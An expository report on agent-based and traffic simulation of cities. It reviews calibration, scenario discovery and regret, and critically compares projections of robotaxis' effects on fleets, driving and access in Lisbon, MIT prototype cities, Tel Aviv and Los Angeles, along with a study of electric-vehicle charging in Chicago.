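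Faster computing does not solve the shortage of data. *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases* (2018) reports that adding a little detail to a model can greatly increase the amount of data needed to calibrate it.

Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs and measures how strongly the output responds, which helps a modeller decide which details deserve effort. Varying one input at a time can mislead, because inputs can reinforce one another. In an invented town, cheap robotaxis alone might add 3% to traffic and a reduced bus timetable alone might add 2%, while the two together might add 15% because the remaining bus passengers stop taking the bus. Researchers therefore vary inputs jointly. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) does this for Schelling's segregation model, with five runs of each combination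 to allow for chance.

### What pedestrian counts revealed in Otley

*Quantifying the ambient population using hourly population footfall data* (Crols and Malleson, 2019) describes a model of the town of Otley that started with 11,807 commuters. Each agent has a motivation for every activity, such as working or shopping, which grows while the agent does something else and falls while the agent does that activity. The agent next does the activity with the strongest motivation. Crols and Malleson adjusted the motivations by hand until the agents worked and shopped at roughly the hours reported in a national time-use survey. They then compared the number of agents passing eight points in the town with the counts from sensors there.

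With commuters alone, the simulated streets emptied at about 10:00, after the morning rush, while the real ones did not. Crols and Malleson showed the results to residents and a local business organisation, who suggested several missing groups, including retired people, parents on the school run and pupils allowed out at lunchtime. Adding 32,535 retired people to the model removed the mid-morning drop. The largest remaining difference between the model and the real streets was at about 15:00, when schools close.

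A later review by Malleson and colleagues says the first version predicted too few pedestrians. That is true of the mid-morning, but the comparison could not show whether the total was too low, because Crols and Malleson had put both sets of counts on a common scale. This shows whether the busy and quiet hours match but hides any difference in overall numbers.

They also had no second data set to test the improved model on. Holding back some of the sensor counts would not have helped, because the average weekday pattern would have been the same in both halves. The retired agents also had a known fault: too many of them did all their activities first thing in the morning, which did not match the time-use survey. The gap they filled was also in the morning, so part of the improvement may have come from this fault. All the agents move at about walking pace and there is no traffic, so a planner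 could not use this version to study robotaxis.

### Two rules that fit the same town

McCulloch and colleagues note that equifinality is common in agent-based models because they have many parameters. It is most serious when the model is meant to study something new.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people each make one trip a day, 700 by car for €5 and 300 by bus for €2. Two modellers explain these figures differently. One uses a price rule, under which people travel by car if they are willing to pay €5. The other uses a licence rule, under which people travel by car if they can drive. In both models, everyone else takes the bus. The first modeller calibrates by making 700 residents willing to pay €5, and the second by giving 700 residents a licence. Both models then reproduce the town's travel exactly. After this calibration, a robotaxi service opens in the town and charges €5 a trip.

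| | Car or robotaxi trips | Bus trips |
|---|---|---|
| Today, under either rule | 700 | 300 |
| With robotaxis, under the price rule | 700 | 300 |
| With robotaxis, under the licence rule | 1,000 | 0 |

Under the price rule nothing changes, because the bus passengers are not willing to pay €5. Under the licence rule every bus passenger switches, and car trips rise by 43%, not counting the trips robotaxis make empty between customers. More counts of today's trips would not help the council choose between the two models.

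Other data might help test a model's rules. If a survey found that half of the bus passengers had licences and could use a car, a rule that people ride the bus because they lack a licence would be wrong for them. Surveys like this can't answer some questions, because past travel doesn't show how much farther from work people would live if they could sleep on the way, or how many errands they would send an empty car to do. Early robotaxi services provide some evidence, but only from particular cities at current fares and fleet sizes.

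The central difficulty in modelling a new technology such as driverless cars is that calibration narrows a model's rules to those consistent with the past, when every car needed a driver.

### Running many futures

One response is to stop looking for a single correct model. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of deep uncertainty by Robert Lempert and others as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the possible outcomes. The effect of robotaxis on a city is uncertain in all three ways.

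Steven Bankes described the alternative, exploratory modelling, in a 1993 article. A modeller runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions to learn what would follow from each. Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed this into a method for choosing policies in a 2003 book for RAND, an American research organisation. The aim is to find a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

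The modeller can run scenarios with every setting that survived calibration, including both the price rule and the licence rule, and with wide ranges for quantities that have no data, such as future fares. Trying every combination would take too long, since ten values for each of six unknowns gives a million combinations. Modellers usually draw a Latin hypercube sample instead. For 100 runs, they divide the range of each unknown into 100 equal slices and use each slice exactly once, so the runs cover the whole of every range.

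Modellers then run every policy in every sampled future and search for the conditions under which a policy fails. Torres Lahoz and colleagues describe a common search method, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box that contains all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the box with the highest share of failures. The result is a short description of the conditions for failure, such as "fares below €1 a kilometre and a bus timetable cut by more than 20%".

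Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the box contains 150 futures, 120 of them failures. Its density, the share of its futures that are failures, is 80%. Its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, is 60%. Shrinking the box usually raises density and lowers coverage, so someone has to decide which matters more.

*The value of scenario discovery in land-use modeling* (Engelberg, 2024) describes a test of the regional transport plan for Sacramento, California, across many possible futures. The plan met all its goals for emissions, mobility and equity in 12% of them. Success depended mainly on petrol prices, fuel efficiency, employment growth and how strongly people's driving responds to travel time. Planners can't control most of these factors, but they can monitor them and adjust the plan.

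### Choosing by regret

Analysts often compare policies across futures by calculating regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result any available policy achieved in the same future. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a council that wants less traffic is deciding whether to introduce a road charge before robotaxis arrive.

| Future | Traffic without charge | Traffic with charge | Regret without charge | Regret with charge |
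|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people share rides | −15% | −10% | 0 | 5 |
| Few people use robotaxis | +5% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Many people ride alone | +10% | +2% | 8 | 0 |
| Cheap rides replace the bus | +40% | +15% | 25 | 0 |

The largest regret is 25 percentage points without the charge and 5 points with it, so a council that wanted to limit its worst regret would introduce the charge. It would not need to estimate how likely each future is, but it would know that the charge would be a small mistake if most people shared rides.

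Probabilities still matter to anyone who disagrees. A councillor who wants the lowest average traffic should oppose the charge only if the ride-sharing future is more likely than all the others combined, because having no charge is better by 5 points in that future and worse by at least 5 in each of the others. This narrows the dispute about robotaxis to whether people will share rides.

A policy with low regret can still give a bad result. If the council had promised to keep traffic growth to 10%, both policies would meet that target in three futures and miss it in the fourth, even though the charge has no regret there. The council would need to look for a third policy. The table also leaves out what the charge costs drivers, and a council that cared about this would need to measure it too.

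### A test around Baltimore and Washington

Engelberg applied the method to self-driving cars and housing in the region around Baltimore and Washington. The model, SILO, simulates individual households deciding each year from 2015 to 2030 whether to move and where. Engelberg generated 100 scenarios by varying six unknowns, including the cost of running a car, the amount of new building on former car parks and how much people still care about living near work. He ran each scenario under five policy options: no new policy, more homes allowed near railway stations, a higher fuel price, and each of these two measures with a six-year delay. He used seven indicators to measure where households lived and what housing cost.

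Even the direction of the change was uncertain. The two central cities had between 2.7% fewer and 6.1% more households than in a run without self-driving cars, with an average of 1.4% more. Engelberg had expected the cars to spread people outwards. City centres had lost residents in several previous studies, none of which examined more than six scenarios.

Allowing more homes near stations was the most dependable option, succeeding in more than 90% of scenarios on five of the seven indicators. Delaying it made it less robust on nearly all of them. The higher fuel price did best at attracting households to the central cities but was middling or poor on the other indicators. Doing nothing often beat the other policies on particular indicators.

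Engelberg counted a result as a failure if its regret was above the median of all the regrets greater than zero, so about half of those regrets count as failures however small they are. "Succeeded" therefore means only that a policy did not fall far behind the other options, not that the region met a housing or environmental target.

The test of the fuel price was also weak. Because SILO was not connected to a traffic model, Engelberg represented an extra cent per mile as a 0.5% cut in travel times. Households' moves never created congestion in these runs. The article also gives the added building capacity near stations as 25% in its text but 50% in its list of policies. A regional planner could reasonably use the ranking to decide what to examine next, but the margins between policies could easily change in a fuller model.

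Engelberg also compared the 100 scenarios with sets of eight or nine extreme ones, similar to the few stories about the future that planners often write. The large sample was most useful for finding the conditions in which a contingent policy, one worth adopting only in some futures, is likely to succeed.

### Who chooses the futures

Modellers still choose the ranges. Engelberg assumed that the importance people attach to living near jobs and services would fall by between 0% and 25%. The studies cited for that range estimate that a related quantity, the value people put on travel time, would fall by 18% to 50%. A wider range might have produced a different ranking.

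Robustness scores depend on the range of values the modeller samples. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a policy fails whenever running a car costs less than 5 cents a mile. If the modeller samples evenly from Engelberg's range of 2.1 to 12.3 cents, the policy fails in 28% of futures. If the range starts at 4 cents instead, it fails in 12%. Only the range differs between the two cases, so a score of this kind is not a probability of success.

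Ranges can also cover some unknowns and omit others. In *Participatory model-based policy exploration for the mobility transition*, Führer, d'Hont and colleagues (2025) used an agent-based model of The Hague to run 16 combinations of transport policies through 100 scenarios, with five repeats of each, or 8,000 runs. The scenarios varied four quantities describing residents' social networks, how many residents reconsider their travel each year and how many adopt an innovation early, but not the value that residents place on time or comfort. When students used the results in workshops to choose policies, they tended to look at the chart of averages rather than the one that showed every scenario, and so set aside much of the uncertainty in the results.

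The structure of the model raises a harder problem, because it usually stays the same in every run. In *Evaluating Impacts of Traffic Regulations in Complex Mobility Systems Using Scenario-Based Simulations*, Burzacchi and Pistore (2026) state that their simulation of a traffic restriction in Bologna assumes the relevant factors and the relationships between them are already known. Similarly, Engelberg's model takes the future location of jobs as given, so employers could not follow their workers to the suburbs in any of the 500 runs, and choosing different ranges would not have changed that.

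Researchers usually respond by comparing several models. The study of Scottish farms did this on a small scale by allowing each rule to be switched on or off, and a city could likewise test the price rule and the licence rule on the same set of scenarios. If a road charge does well under both rules, the council does not need to know which is right. If it does well under only one, a survey to find out which rule is right would be worth paying for.

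Published studies of self-driving cars and housing are of limited use for this purpose because, as Engelberg observes, they differ in city, model and assumptions at once. Two earlier studies had different results even though both used SILO. In one, the centre of Austin lost 5.3% of its population, while in the other, the appeal of Munich's centre largely offset the pull of the suburbs. Researchers would need to run different models on one city with the same inputs to find out how much of such a difference comes from the model.

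Such a comparison is informative only to the extent that the models differ. If every model keeps the bus timetable fixed, none of them will predict cuts to it, and a council might mistake their agreement for evidence that bus services won't be cut.

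## Simulations of self-driving and electric vehicles in real cities

Engelberg's model simulated where households live but not the traffic they create. City transport simulations instead usually keep homes and workplaces fixed and simulate each resident's trips over one day, along with the queues those trips create. During the 2010s, researchers began using them to estimate how many self-driving cars a city would need and how far those cars would drive.

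### How a simulated day settles down

MATSim, short for Multi-Agent Transport Simulation, is a widely used open-source program of this kind. Each agent starts with a plan for the day, such as leaving home at 7:40, driving to work by a particular route, shopping on the way back and returning home by 18:30. Modellers usually derive these plans from a synthetic population and a travel survey. The program then repeats a loop:

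1. It runs everyone's plan at once on the road network. Each road has room for a limited number of cars and lets only so many through per minute, so a queue forms wherever too many plans use the same road at the same time.
2. It gives each plan a score. Time spent on activities adds points, while travelling, arriving late and paying fares subtract them.
3. It lets a small share of the agents, often about a tenth, try a copy of a plan with a different route, departure time or means of transport. The others pick from the plans they have already tried, mostly the ones with high scores.
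4. It runs the new set of plans.

Each agent stores a few plans and drops the worst when its memory is full. The average score rises quickly at first and levels off once few agents can find a better plan. Modellers treat the resulting day as typical.

A common scoring rule for an activity that lasts *t* hours is

*S* = *β*·*t*\*·ln(*t*/*t*₀)

Here *t*\* is the usual length of the activity, *β* is the value of one more hour at that length, and *t*₀ is the length at which the activity earns no points. Because of the logarithm, each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If *β* is 6 points and people usually spend 15 hours a day at home, a resident who gets only 14.5 hours at home loses 6 × 15 × ln(15/14.5), or about 3 points. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each hour of travel also subtracts 2 points and each euro spent subtracts 1.

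| Plan | Hours travelling | Points for travel | Points for lost time at home | Points for money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on clear roads | 1 | −2 | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| Drive on congested roads | 1.5 | −3 | −3 | −6 | −12 |
| Take a bus with its own lane | 1.5 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 |

When the roads are clear, a simulated resident does better by driving than by taking the bus. If thousands of others also choose to drive, the roads fill up, driving becomes worse than the bus, and some agents switch back. The numbers of drivers and bus riders settle when neither group has much to gain by switching.

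This loop searches for a pattern that no simulated person wants to change, and its rounds do not represent real days. The result therefore describes where a city might settle after a new service arrives, but not the years of adjustment before it settles.

*Sustainable Automated Mobility-On-Demand Strategies in Dense Urban Areas* (Nahmias-Biran, Dadashev and Levi, 2023) describes another system that reaches a balance in a similar way. One program works out everyone's trips from statistical models of travel choice, and a second simulates the traffic. The second passes its travel times back to the first, and the two programs repeat this until the times barely change between rounds.

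### Adding a fleet and a dispatcher

To add robotaxis, modellers need a dispatcher, a part of the program that assigns vehicles to passengers as requests come in throughout the simulated day. If passengers ride alone, the dispatcher typically sends the nearest free car, which drives there empty through the same traffic as other vehicles. After dropping the passenger off, the car parks, returns to a depot or moves to where the next request is likely.

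Pooled rides, in which strangers making different trips share a vehicle, are harder to arrange because the dispatcher must also consider cars already carrying people and check whether a detour would delay any of them too much. The limits on delay strongly affect the result, since passengers who accept longer delays are easier to combine.

The International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), for example, required each trip to start within five minutes of the time the passenger wanted. The ride could take at most 20% longer than the direct journey, and never more than ten extra minutes. A ten-minute trip could therefore take up to 17 minutes, including five minutes of waiting and a two-minute detour. Up to eight people could share a vehicle.

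### Lisbon without private cars

Researchers at the Forum, an intergovernmental organisation linked to the OECD, asked what would happen if shared self-driving cars replaced every private car, taxi and bus in Lisbon.

The researchers used the city's travel survey to generate a synthetic set of weekday trips, each with an origin, destination, time, purpose and traveller's age. About 1.2 million trips a day are inside the city limits. Simple rules determined how people travelled, instead of agents comparing scores. People walked or cycled any trip under one kilometre. In scenarios that kept the metro, travellers took it if both ends of the trip were near a station and they needed no more than one change. Shared cars carried everyone else. Nobody could stay at home, travel more often or refuse to share.

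The researchers tested a fleet of TaxiBots, which pool passengers, and a fleet of AutoVots, which carry one passenger at a time. They also ran versions in which the shared cars served only half of the trips not made on foot or by metro, and private cars served the other half. Lisbon's existing fleet was 203,000 cars.

| Trips by shared car | Service | Metro | Cars needed, as a share of today's | Change in car-kilometres over a weekday |
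|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Pooled | Yes | 10% | +6% |
| All | Pooled | No | 13% | +22% |
| All | One passenger at a time | Yes | 17% | +44% |
| All | One passenger at a time | No | 23% | +89% |
| Half | Pooled | Yes | 78% | +30% |
| Half | Pooled | No | 102% | +60% |
| Half | One passenger at a time | Yes | 82% | +51% |
| Half | One passenger at a time | No | 107% | +91% |

The study's best-known claim, that nine out of ten cars could be removed, comes from the first row. The fleet can be so small because each car would be used much more. A private car in Lisbon was in use for about 50 minutes a day and covered 30 kilometres, whereas a shared car would be in use for about 12 hours and cover nearly 200. Passengers would wait just under four minutes on average. Doubling the maximum wait to ten minutes shrank the fleet by another 11%. Making all the cars electric, with a range of 175 kilometres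 and half-hour charging stops, increased the fleet by only 2%.

Lisbon could also remove its on-street parking in every scenario where shared cars made all the trips, which would free almost 20% of the street area between the kerbs.

Total driving nevertheless rose in all eight scenarios because the cars drove empty between passengers, pooled cars made detours, and former bus passengers travelled by car. Those passengers accounted for about 30% of all car-kilometres in the pooled scenarios and nearly 50% in the others. In the morning peak, driving rose by 9% with pooled cars and the metro, and by 103% with single-passenger cars and no metro. The researchers considered only the smaller increase manageable.

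The 6% figure compares the shared fleet with today's cars and leaves out the buses that the fleet also replaced. According to the Forum, buses account for 13% of vehicle-kilometres in Lisbon. If that share holds for these trips, including the buses in today's total would turn the 6% rise into a fall of about 7%. Vehicle-kilometres would still rise in the other scenarios with full adoption.

The half-adoption scenarios, which the Forum presented as a warning about the transition, also abolished the buses and put half of the former bus passengers into private cars. Cars' share of trips rose from 48% in the baseline to 70% in the half-adoption scenario with a metro, split equally between private and shared cars. The extra 30% of driving is therefore not an estimate of what would happen if half of Lisbon's drivers switched to pooled robotaxis while the buses kept running.

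The researchers acknowledged that they had left out costs and any extra trips that a cheaper or faster service might encourage. The model also covers only weekday trips within the city, while the wider metropolitan area has more than 5 million trips a day. A family might keep its car to visit relatives outside Lisbon. The researchers also did not simulate how individual vehicles delay one another. With twice as much traffic in the morning peak, real trips would probably take longer and the city would need more cars than the table shows.

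The Forum's Corporate Partnership Board, whose members are companies, initiated and funded the project. The tyre maker Michelin and the carmaker Nissan took part. Both have an interest in how cities treat such fleets, although the finding that a city could manage with a tenth of its cars does not obviously favour either company.

### How a later Lisbon simulation found less driving

The study's principal author, Luis Martinez, and José Viegas, who supervised it, later presented a revised simulation in *Concepts and impacts of new urban shared mobility alternatives*. It kept the metro and replaced all other motorised trips with shared taxis, or with a mix of shared taxis and on-demand minibuses. Minibus passengers had to book at least half an hour ahead and might have to walk up to 400 metres to board.

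With shared taxis alone, vehicle-kilometres fell to 86% of the current level, whereas the earlier study had found a rise. With both shared taxis and minibuses, they fell to 77% over the day and 63% at the peak. The revised rules made pooling easier by allowing longer waits, from five minutes for short trips to ten for long ones. The new figures are also "weighted" vehicle-kilometres, but Martinez and Viegas do not define the weighting in their slides. If a bus counts for more than a car, removing buses would lower the total, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better pooling.

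They also tested a gradual transition in which people kept 20%, 40% or 60% of their private car trips. Peak traffic was 75%, 87% or 98% of the current level, respectively. Partial adoption reduced traffic this time, probably largely because the former bus passengers stayed in shared vehicles instead of driving.

Vehicle size also mattered in a simulation of Singapore. The US Department of Transportation's *A Simulation Study in Singapore Found That Automated Demand-Responsive Transit Could Reduce* (2025) summarises the study, which modelled the 2030 road network and found that on-demand automated transit needed up to 50% fewer vehicle-miles than driverless shared taxis.

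### Austin, Singapore and New York

Several other early studies held trips fixed and estimated how many vehicles could serve them. The International Transport Forum reviewed five. In one, Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman (2014) simulated a hypothetical city about the size of Austin, Texas, rather than Austin's actual streets and travellers. They assumed that shared self-driving cars would serve 3.5% of trips, one party at a time. Each car would carry 31 to 41 people a day, arrive in under 20 seconds on average and replace nearly 12 private cars. The distance driven for these trips would rise by 11%, mostly because cars would drive empty to the next passenger or to a better waiting place. Greenhouse gas emissions would still fall by 5.6% compared with typical American cars.

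The short waits in that study depend on fleet size and the density of requests, which an invented city can only approximate. Fagnant and Kockelman also did not measure congestion. This omission may matter little at 3.5% of trips, but it would matter a lot if a city applied the 12-to-1 ratio to all its cars.

Spieser and colleagues (2014) found that a fleet a third the size could replace every private vehicle in Singapore. The difference from Lisbon's 17% may partly reflect the different city and method of calculation, so it would be unwise to apply either figure to other cities. Santi and colleagues (2014) found from a year of New York taxi trips that combining rides could cut taxi mileage by 40% without delaying anyone by more than five minutes. The Forum noted that the study did not account for lower fares attracting people who might otherwise have walked or taken the subway.

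These studies were projections, made before any city had a large robotaxi service. They estimated how few cars could make today's trips if a central dispatcher controlled them all, a narrower question than the headlines suggested.

### Letting travellers choose

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let simulated travellers decide whether to use the new service. To get results that would apply to more than one place, they grouped 331 cities into 12 types according to features such as metro use, density and congestion. For some of the types they built a prototype city, an artificial city with the average characteristics of its type, and simulated an ordinary weekday in it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Insights into Future Mobility* (2019) reports results for three prototypes:

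- **A sprawling, car-dependent city** of 2.8 million people, of the same type as Baltimore and Tampa.
- **A dense, car-dependent city** of 4.6 million, of the same type as Boston and Toronto.
- **A transit-oriented city** of 5.6 million, of the same type as Berlin and Singapore.

In the main scenario, robotaxis replace taxis and ride-hailing at half the current taxi fare. Passengers who agree to share pay about 30% less than that. The researchers assumed that people would like robotaxis exactly as much as ride-hailing with a human driver, and that the fleet would be large enough to meet demand. They did not include privately owned self-driving cars.

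| | Sprawling | Dense, car-dependent | Transit-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trips by taxi, ride-hailing or robotaxi | 5% → 13% | 4% → 13% | 2% → 6% |
| Share of trips by public transport | 4% → 3% | 10% → 8.5% | 38% → 36% |
| Total number of trips | +4% | +2% | almost no change |
| Vehicle-kilometres, robotaxis added | +9% | +26% | +29% |
| Vehicle-kilometres, robotaxis replace public transport | +14% | +39% | not run |
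| Vehicle-kilometres, robotaxis linked to rail | +13% | +29% | +8% |
| Travel time relative to empty roads, robotaxis added | +9% | +43% | +8% |

In the dense, car-dependent city, a trip that would take 20 minutes on empty roads went from about 23 minutes to about 32. The chapter's summary misleadingly says that robotaxis would "mildly increase congestion" in such a city. The 29% rise in vehicle-kilometres in the transit-oriented city amounts to only about 10 million a day, because people there drive little to begin with.

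In the sprawling city, many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have driven, and the distance driven in private cars fell by 14%, but total driving still rose. In the other two cities, more of the passengers would otherwise have taken buses or trains, walked or cycled, so a larger share of robotaxi mileage was new traffic.

One policy linked robotaxis to rail with a 20% subsidy for rides to and from stations and a limit on the length of other robotaxi trips. In the transit-oriented city, this cut the rise in driving from 29% to 8%. Another scenario there raised the cost of owning a car by $12,000 a year to cut car ownership by 25%. Driving still rose by 13%, and congestion was no better than with robotaxis alone, partly because robotaxis, unlike private cars, drive empty between trips.

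*Evaluating the systemic effects of automated mobility-on-demand services* (Oke, Akkinepally and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the two car-dependent cities. It concludes that dense car-dependent cities should not disinvest in public transport, and that linking robotaxis to public transport in these cities gives better results for both driving and congestion. The 2019 figures support the conclusion on congestion, which rose by 36% with the link and 43% without it. However, driving rose slightly more with the link (29%) than without it (26%). The benefit of linking robotaxis to rail in this type of city is therefore less certain than the benefit of keeping the trains.

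A prototype city has the average traffic of its type, but not any real city's bridges or bottlenecks. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues applied a related method to the Tel Aviv metropolitan area as planned for 2040, with three new metro lines and three light rail lines. In the simulation, robotaxis again cost half the taxi fare. Public transport lost 3.4% of its trips and private cars lost 2.5%, but walking and cycling lost 34%. Congestion rose by 4%.

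The Tel Aviv numbers should be read with caution. The simulation had about 34 times as many robotaxi trips as the baseline had taxi trips, or roughly a million a day. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues fixed the fleet at 9,723 vehicles, so each would have to serve about 110 trips a day, compared with about 40 in the pooled Lisbon fleet. Unless nearly all the rides were pooled, many passengers could not have found a car, and the simulated shift away from walking may be too large. The researchers say that their dispatcher was very simple and could not reposition empty cars.

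### Why the projections disagree

Richter, Hagenmaier and colleagues (2022), in *Smart cities, urban mobility and autonomous vehicles*, found published estimates of the effect of self-driving vehicles on total mileage that ran from a 35% fall to a 341% rise. Much of the disagreement among fleet studies comes down to four quantities, which a short formula connects:

*V* = *T*·*d* / (*o*·(1 − *e*))

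*V* is the distance vehicles drive, *T* is the number of trips people make in them, and *d* is the average length of a trip. *o* is the average number of people in a vehicle that has passengers, and *e* is the share of the distance that vehicles drive empty. The formula ignores detours.

Suppose 1,000 people each travel 5 kilometres a day, 700 driving alone and 300 taking the bus. Robotaxis then enter service and drive 15% of their distance empty.

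| Who switches to robotaxis | People per occupied vehicle | Vehicle-kilometres, excluding buses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 3,500 | |
| All 700 drivers | 1 | 4,118 | +18% |
| All 700 drivers | 1.5 | 2,745 | −22% |
| All 700 drivers and 200 bus passengers | 1 | 5,294 | +51% |
| All 700 drivers and 200 bus passengers | 1.5 | 3,529 | +1% |

The robotaxis are equally efficient in all four cases, but driving falls by a fifth in one and rises by half in another. Assumptions about who switches to robotaxis and who shares rides therefore largely determine a study's result. The next table compares these assumptions in the main studies.

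| Study | Who switches | Sharing | Price | Empty running | Projected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fagnant and Kockelman, city of Austin's size | 3.5% of trips, fixed in advance | None | Does not affect who switches | Main cause of extra driving | One shared car replaces nearly 12; distance +11% |
| International Transport Forum, Lisbon, pooled with metro | All car and taxi trips, and bus trips that the metro cannot serve | Everyone accepts it, within delay limits | Left out | Included, with detours | 10% of today's cars; car-kilometres +6% |
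| International Transport Forum, Lisbon, single passengers with metro | The same | None | Left out | Included | 17% of today's cars; car-kilometres +44% |
| Martinez and Viegas, Lisbon, taxis and minibuses | All trips by road vehicle, except any car trips that the scenario keeps | Everyone accepts it | Worked out afterwards | No separate figure | Shared taxis equal to 3% of today's cars, plus minibuses; weighted vehicle-kilometres −23% |
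| MIT Energy Initiative, three prototype cities | Travellers choose | Optional, about 30% cheaper | Half the taxi fare | Included | Vehicle-kilometres +9%, +26% and +29% |
| Nahmias-Biran and colleagues, Tel Aviv in 2040 | Travellers choose | Optional, 30% cheaper | Half the taxi fare | No repositioning of empty cars | Walking and cycling −34%; congestion +4% |

The studies that hold trips fixed are good at estimating how few cars could serve those trips, and they produced the claims about removing 80% or 90% of cars. The studies that let people respond to price and travel time tend to find more driving, because cheap rides attract people who would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. These findings are compatible because a city could have far fewer cars and still have more traffic, as in most of the Lisbon scenarios.

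The practical difficulty for planners is that nobody had good evidence for the two assumptions that matter most, travellers' preferences and fares. In the Lisbon simulation, every passenger accepted sharing a car with a stranger, and the MIT researchers based their travellers' preferences on ride-hailing. The MIT Energy Initiative notes that charging half the taxi fare depends on mature technology, cheap equipment and supportive regulation. If fares stayed close to those of taxis, fewer people would switch, and both the benefits and the extra traffic would be smaller.

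The safest conclusions are about whether total driving rises or falls, and they recur across different models. Pooled fleets need less driving than fleets that carry one passenger at a time. Removing high-capacity public transport increases total driving, modestly in sprawling cities and greatly in dense ones. A city council could use these findings in its planning without relying on the estimated percentages.

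### Electric vehicles in Chicago in 2050

Electric cars pose a different modelling problem from self-driving cars because they make much the same trips as petrol cars. The main uncertainties are how many people will own one, and where and when they will charge it. An agent-based model is useful for studying charging because each simulated car has a home, a route and a time of return.

*Modeling of Mobility and Energy Policies in an Agent-Based Framework* (Alam, Verbas and colleagues, 2026) models the seven counties around Chicago using POLARIS, a simulator from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. POLARIS simulates residents, delivery trucks, buses and trains on the same network over 24 hours, then repeats the day. If a trip takes much longer than an agent expected, the agent may change route or means of transport in the next round, shorten an activity or cancel it.

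The researchers calibrated the model to 2019 and then projected it to 2050, adding the region's planned transit lines and raising the population from 10.4 million to 12.4 million. They report running nine scenarios but describe eight, none of which involves self-driving cars: a baseline, two levels of electrification, a package of freight measures, three kinds of road charge and an expansion of public transport.

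In the baseline, 20.5% of cars and other light vehicles and 6.4% of trucks are electric in 2050. In the high-electrification scenario, the shares are 94% and 50%.

| Scenario | Change in fuel use against the 2050 baseline |
|---|---|
| High electrification | −68% |
| Medium electrification (55% of light vehicles, 10% of trucks) | −23% |
| Freight package, including off-hour deliveries and more use of rail | −12% |
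| Road charge that varies by place and time, with a low rate for poorer drivers | −8% |
| Flat charge per mile | −2% |
| Toll on expressways towards the centre | +11% |

The 68% fall is relative to a future Chicago that has done little to electrify, not to the city today. It also results largely from the adoption rates, which the researchers chose to match regional targets. The model assumes that 94% of light vehicles are electric and works out the consequences, including that trucks would burn most of the remaining fuel.

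The effect of the expressway toll is a better example of a result that the modellers did not put in directly. Alam and colleagues suggest that drivers avoided the toll by taking slower local roads, where cars use more fuel per mile. A planner who multiplied the toll by an average response to price might have expected fuel use to fall.

High electrification increased vehicles' electricity use roughly fivefold. Charging peaked at nearly 4 gigawatts between 7 and 9 pm, after people returned home and plugged in. The demand was concentrated in the city centre and along the lakefront, where it could strain local power lines even if the region had enough generating capacity. Alam and colleagues intended the results for the regional planning agency and for Commonwealth Edison, the largest electric utility in Illinois.

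The utility should probably treat 4 gigawatts as a low estimate. In the high-electrification scenario, the vehicles use about 98 gigawatt-hours a day, but the listed charging sessions add up to only about 50. If the vehicles replaced all the energy they used each day, demand would average about 4 gigawatts over 24 hours, and the evening peak would be higher. The charging analysis leaves out the outermost areas, but Alam and colleagues say very little charging happens there, so this does not seem to explain the gap.

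The result also depends on habits that could change by 2050. Most charging takes place at home in the evening, and cheaper electricity at night or more chargers at workplaces could move much of it to other hours. The study optimised charger locations separately for each level of electrification, whereas a real city would build chargers piecemeal and put some in the wrong places. It also simulated the policies one at a time, so it cannot show how a road charge that discourages driving at busy hours would change the evening peak.

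## Who gains access and where people live

An agent-based model stores a result for every simulated resident, so researchers can compare how a new service affects rich and poor residents, or drivers and people without cars. Planners can learn little about who benefits from a city's total traffic alone.

### Counting what each resident can reach

Planners define access as what a person can reach, such as jobs, shops and clinics. The simplest measure is the number of jobs each resident can reach within a time limit and a budget. The following example uses invented numbers for three residents, a 45-minute limit and a $5 robotaxi fare.

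| Resident | Jobs within reach today | Jobs within reach with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 400,000 | 380,000 |
| No car, can pay $10 a trip | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| No car, can pay $3 a trip | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Average | 173,000 | 263,000 |

Average access rises by 52%, but it falls for two of the three residents. Robotaxis add traffic, which slows both the driver and the bus, and the third resident cannot afford the new service.

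A count has a sharp edge, since a job 46 minutes away adds nothing. Many researchers therefore use a measure called the logsum, which in its simplest form is

*A* = ln Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ)

Here *V*ⱼ is the score of travel option *j*, which falls as the trip gets slower or more expensive. A resident who can walk to work (−6 points) or take the bus (−3) has a logsum of −2.95. Adding a robotaxi that also scores −3 raises the logsum to −2.28, a gain of 0.67 points. Adding an option always raises the logsum unless it makes the other options worse, for example by causing congestion.

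Researchers often convert the gain into dollars by dividing it by the number of points a dollar is worth to that person. If a dollar is worth 0.25 points to a poor resident and 0.1 to a rich one, the same gain comes to $2.68 for the poor resident and $6.69 for the rich one. A comparison in dollars can therefore make a service look better for the rich because a dollar is worth less to them.

### Robotaxis, free transit and a driving charge in Los Angeles

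*How Can Automated Vehicles Increase Access to Marginalized Populations and Reduce Congestion* (Rodier, Kaddoura and Chai, 2022) simulates the Westside Cities area of Los Angeles County using MATSim, in which agents repeatedly revise their daily plans. Residents' trips and incomes come from the regional planning agency's model.

A robotaxi ride cost $0.55 a mile for a passenger riding alone, with a $4 minimum, and $0.15 a mile for a pooled ride, with a $2 minimum. Robotaxis served trips inside the area, including trips to and from public transport. The second scenario also made public transport free; residents had previously paid $7 a day. The third added a charge of $0.16 a mile on private cars, which doubled their running cost.

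Robotaxis took about 35% of trips within the area. Most of these had been car trips, but walking and cycling lost 28% of their trips and public transport lost 53%. Free fares raised public transport use to 8% above its starting level, but that level was only under 2% of all trips.

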